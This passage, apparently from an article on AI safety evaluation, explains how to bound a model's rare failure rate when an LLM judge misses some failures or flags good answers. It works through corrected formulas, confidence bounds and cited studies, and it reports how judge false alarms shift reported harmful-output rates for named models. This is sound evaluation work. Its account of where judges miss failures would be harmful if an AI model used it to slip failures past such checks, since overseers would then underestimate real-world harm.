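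They also applied thresholds from the ARC question set to another set, TruthfulQA. Before any recalibration, all five models exceeded the permitted 20% by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. As with scenarios from the wrong distribution, a smaller δ would not have helped.

### Judges that miss failures

A language model usually judges the answers because people could not read them all. Let θ be the share of failures the judge misses and f the share of good answers it wrongly flags. If the true failure rate is p, the judge flags a share

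r = p(1 − θ) + (1 − p)f

of the answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives an equivalent formula to show that the share a judge reports is not the true rate. Solving for p gives

p = (r − f) / (1 − θ − f).

To put a ceiling on the true failure rate p, the tester needs to know only the judge's miss rate θ. False alarms can only raise r, the rate at which the judge flags answers, so p is at most r/(1 − θ). This bound is the ASTM correction for imperfect inspectors, solved for ε. Suppose the judge flags none of 10,000 answers and is known to miss 20% of failures. The ceiling on r is 0.03%, and dividing by 0.8 gives a ceiling on p of 0.037%. At ten million uses a day, that is about 3,700 failures, compared with 3,000 if the judge missed none.

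In practice the tester has to estimate θ. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a separate set of answers that the judge also sees. Suppose people have identified 100 failures and the judge missed ten. At 97.5% confidence, Clopper and Pearson's formula puts θ at no more than 17.6%. For the 10,000 unflagged answers, it puts r at no more than 0.037% at the same confidence. By the union bound, both hold with at least 95% confidence, so p is at most

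0.0369% / (1 − 0.176) = 0.045%,

or about 4,500 failures a day.

This works only if the 100 labelled failures resemble those that occur in use. When one answer in 10,000 fails, finding 100 failures by labelling random answers takes about a million labels. Testers will be tempted to use failures they provoked or the judge itself found, which are probably easier to recognise. If the judge really misses 90% of the failures that occur in use, the ceiling on the failure rate is 0.3%, or 30,000 failures a day.

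When failures are rare, f matters more than θ for estimating the failure rate instead of bounding it. Suppose the true rate is 0.01%, and the judge misses 20% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good answers. It flags 0.108% of answers, almost eleven times the true rate. Correcting for both errors recovers the 0.01%, but only if f is known very precisely. A tester who believes f is 0.09% would get 0.022%. When there are few flags, having people check each one is more reliable.

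*Noisy but Valid* (2026) presents a test that keeps its stated error rate even though the judge's own error rates are uncertain. The test needs a smaller sample when the judge is better, and a moderately imperfect judge may be enough when the model is very safe. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations still treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or correct them only roughly.

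False alarms, rather than misses, could make the lower ends that Wang and colleagues report too high. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 10% of harmless conversations, the lower end for DeepSeek-R1 would fall only from 72.1% to 69%. For Claude Sonnet 4, it would fall from 19.5% to 10.6% on cybercrime and from 0.1% to zero on chemical and biological threats.
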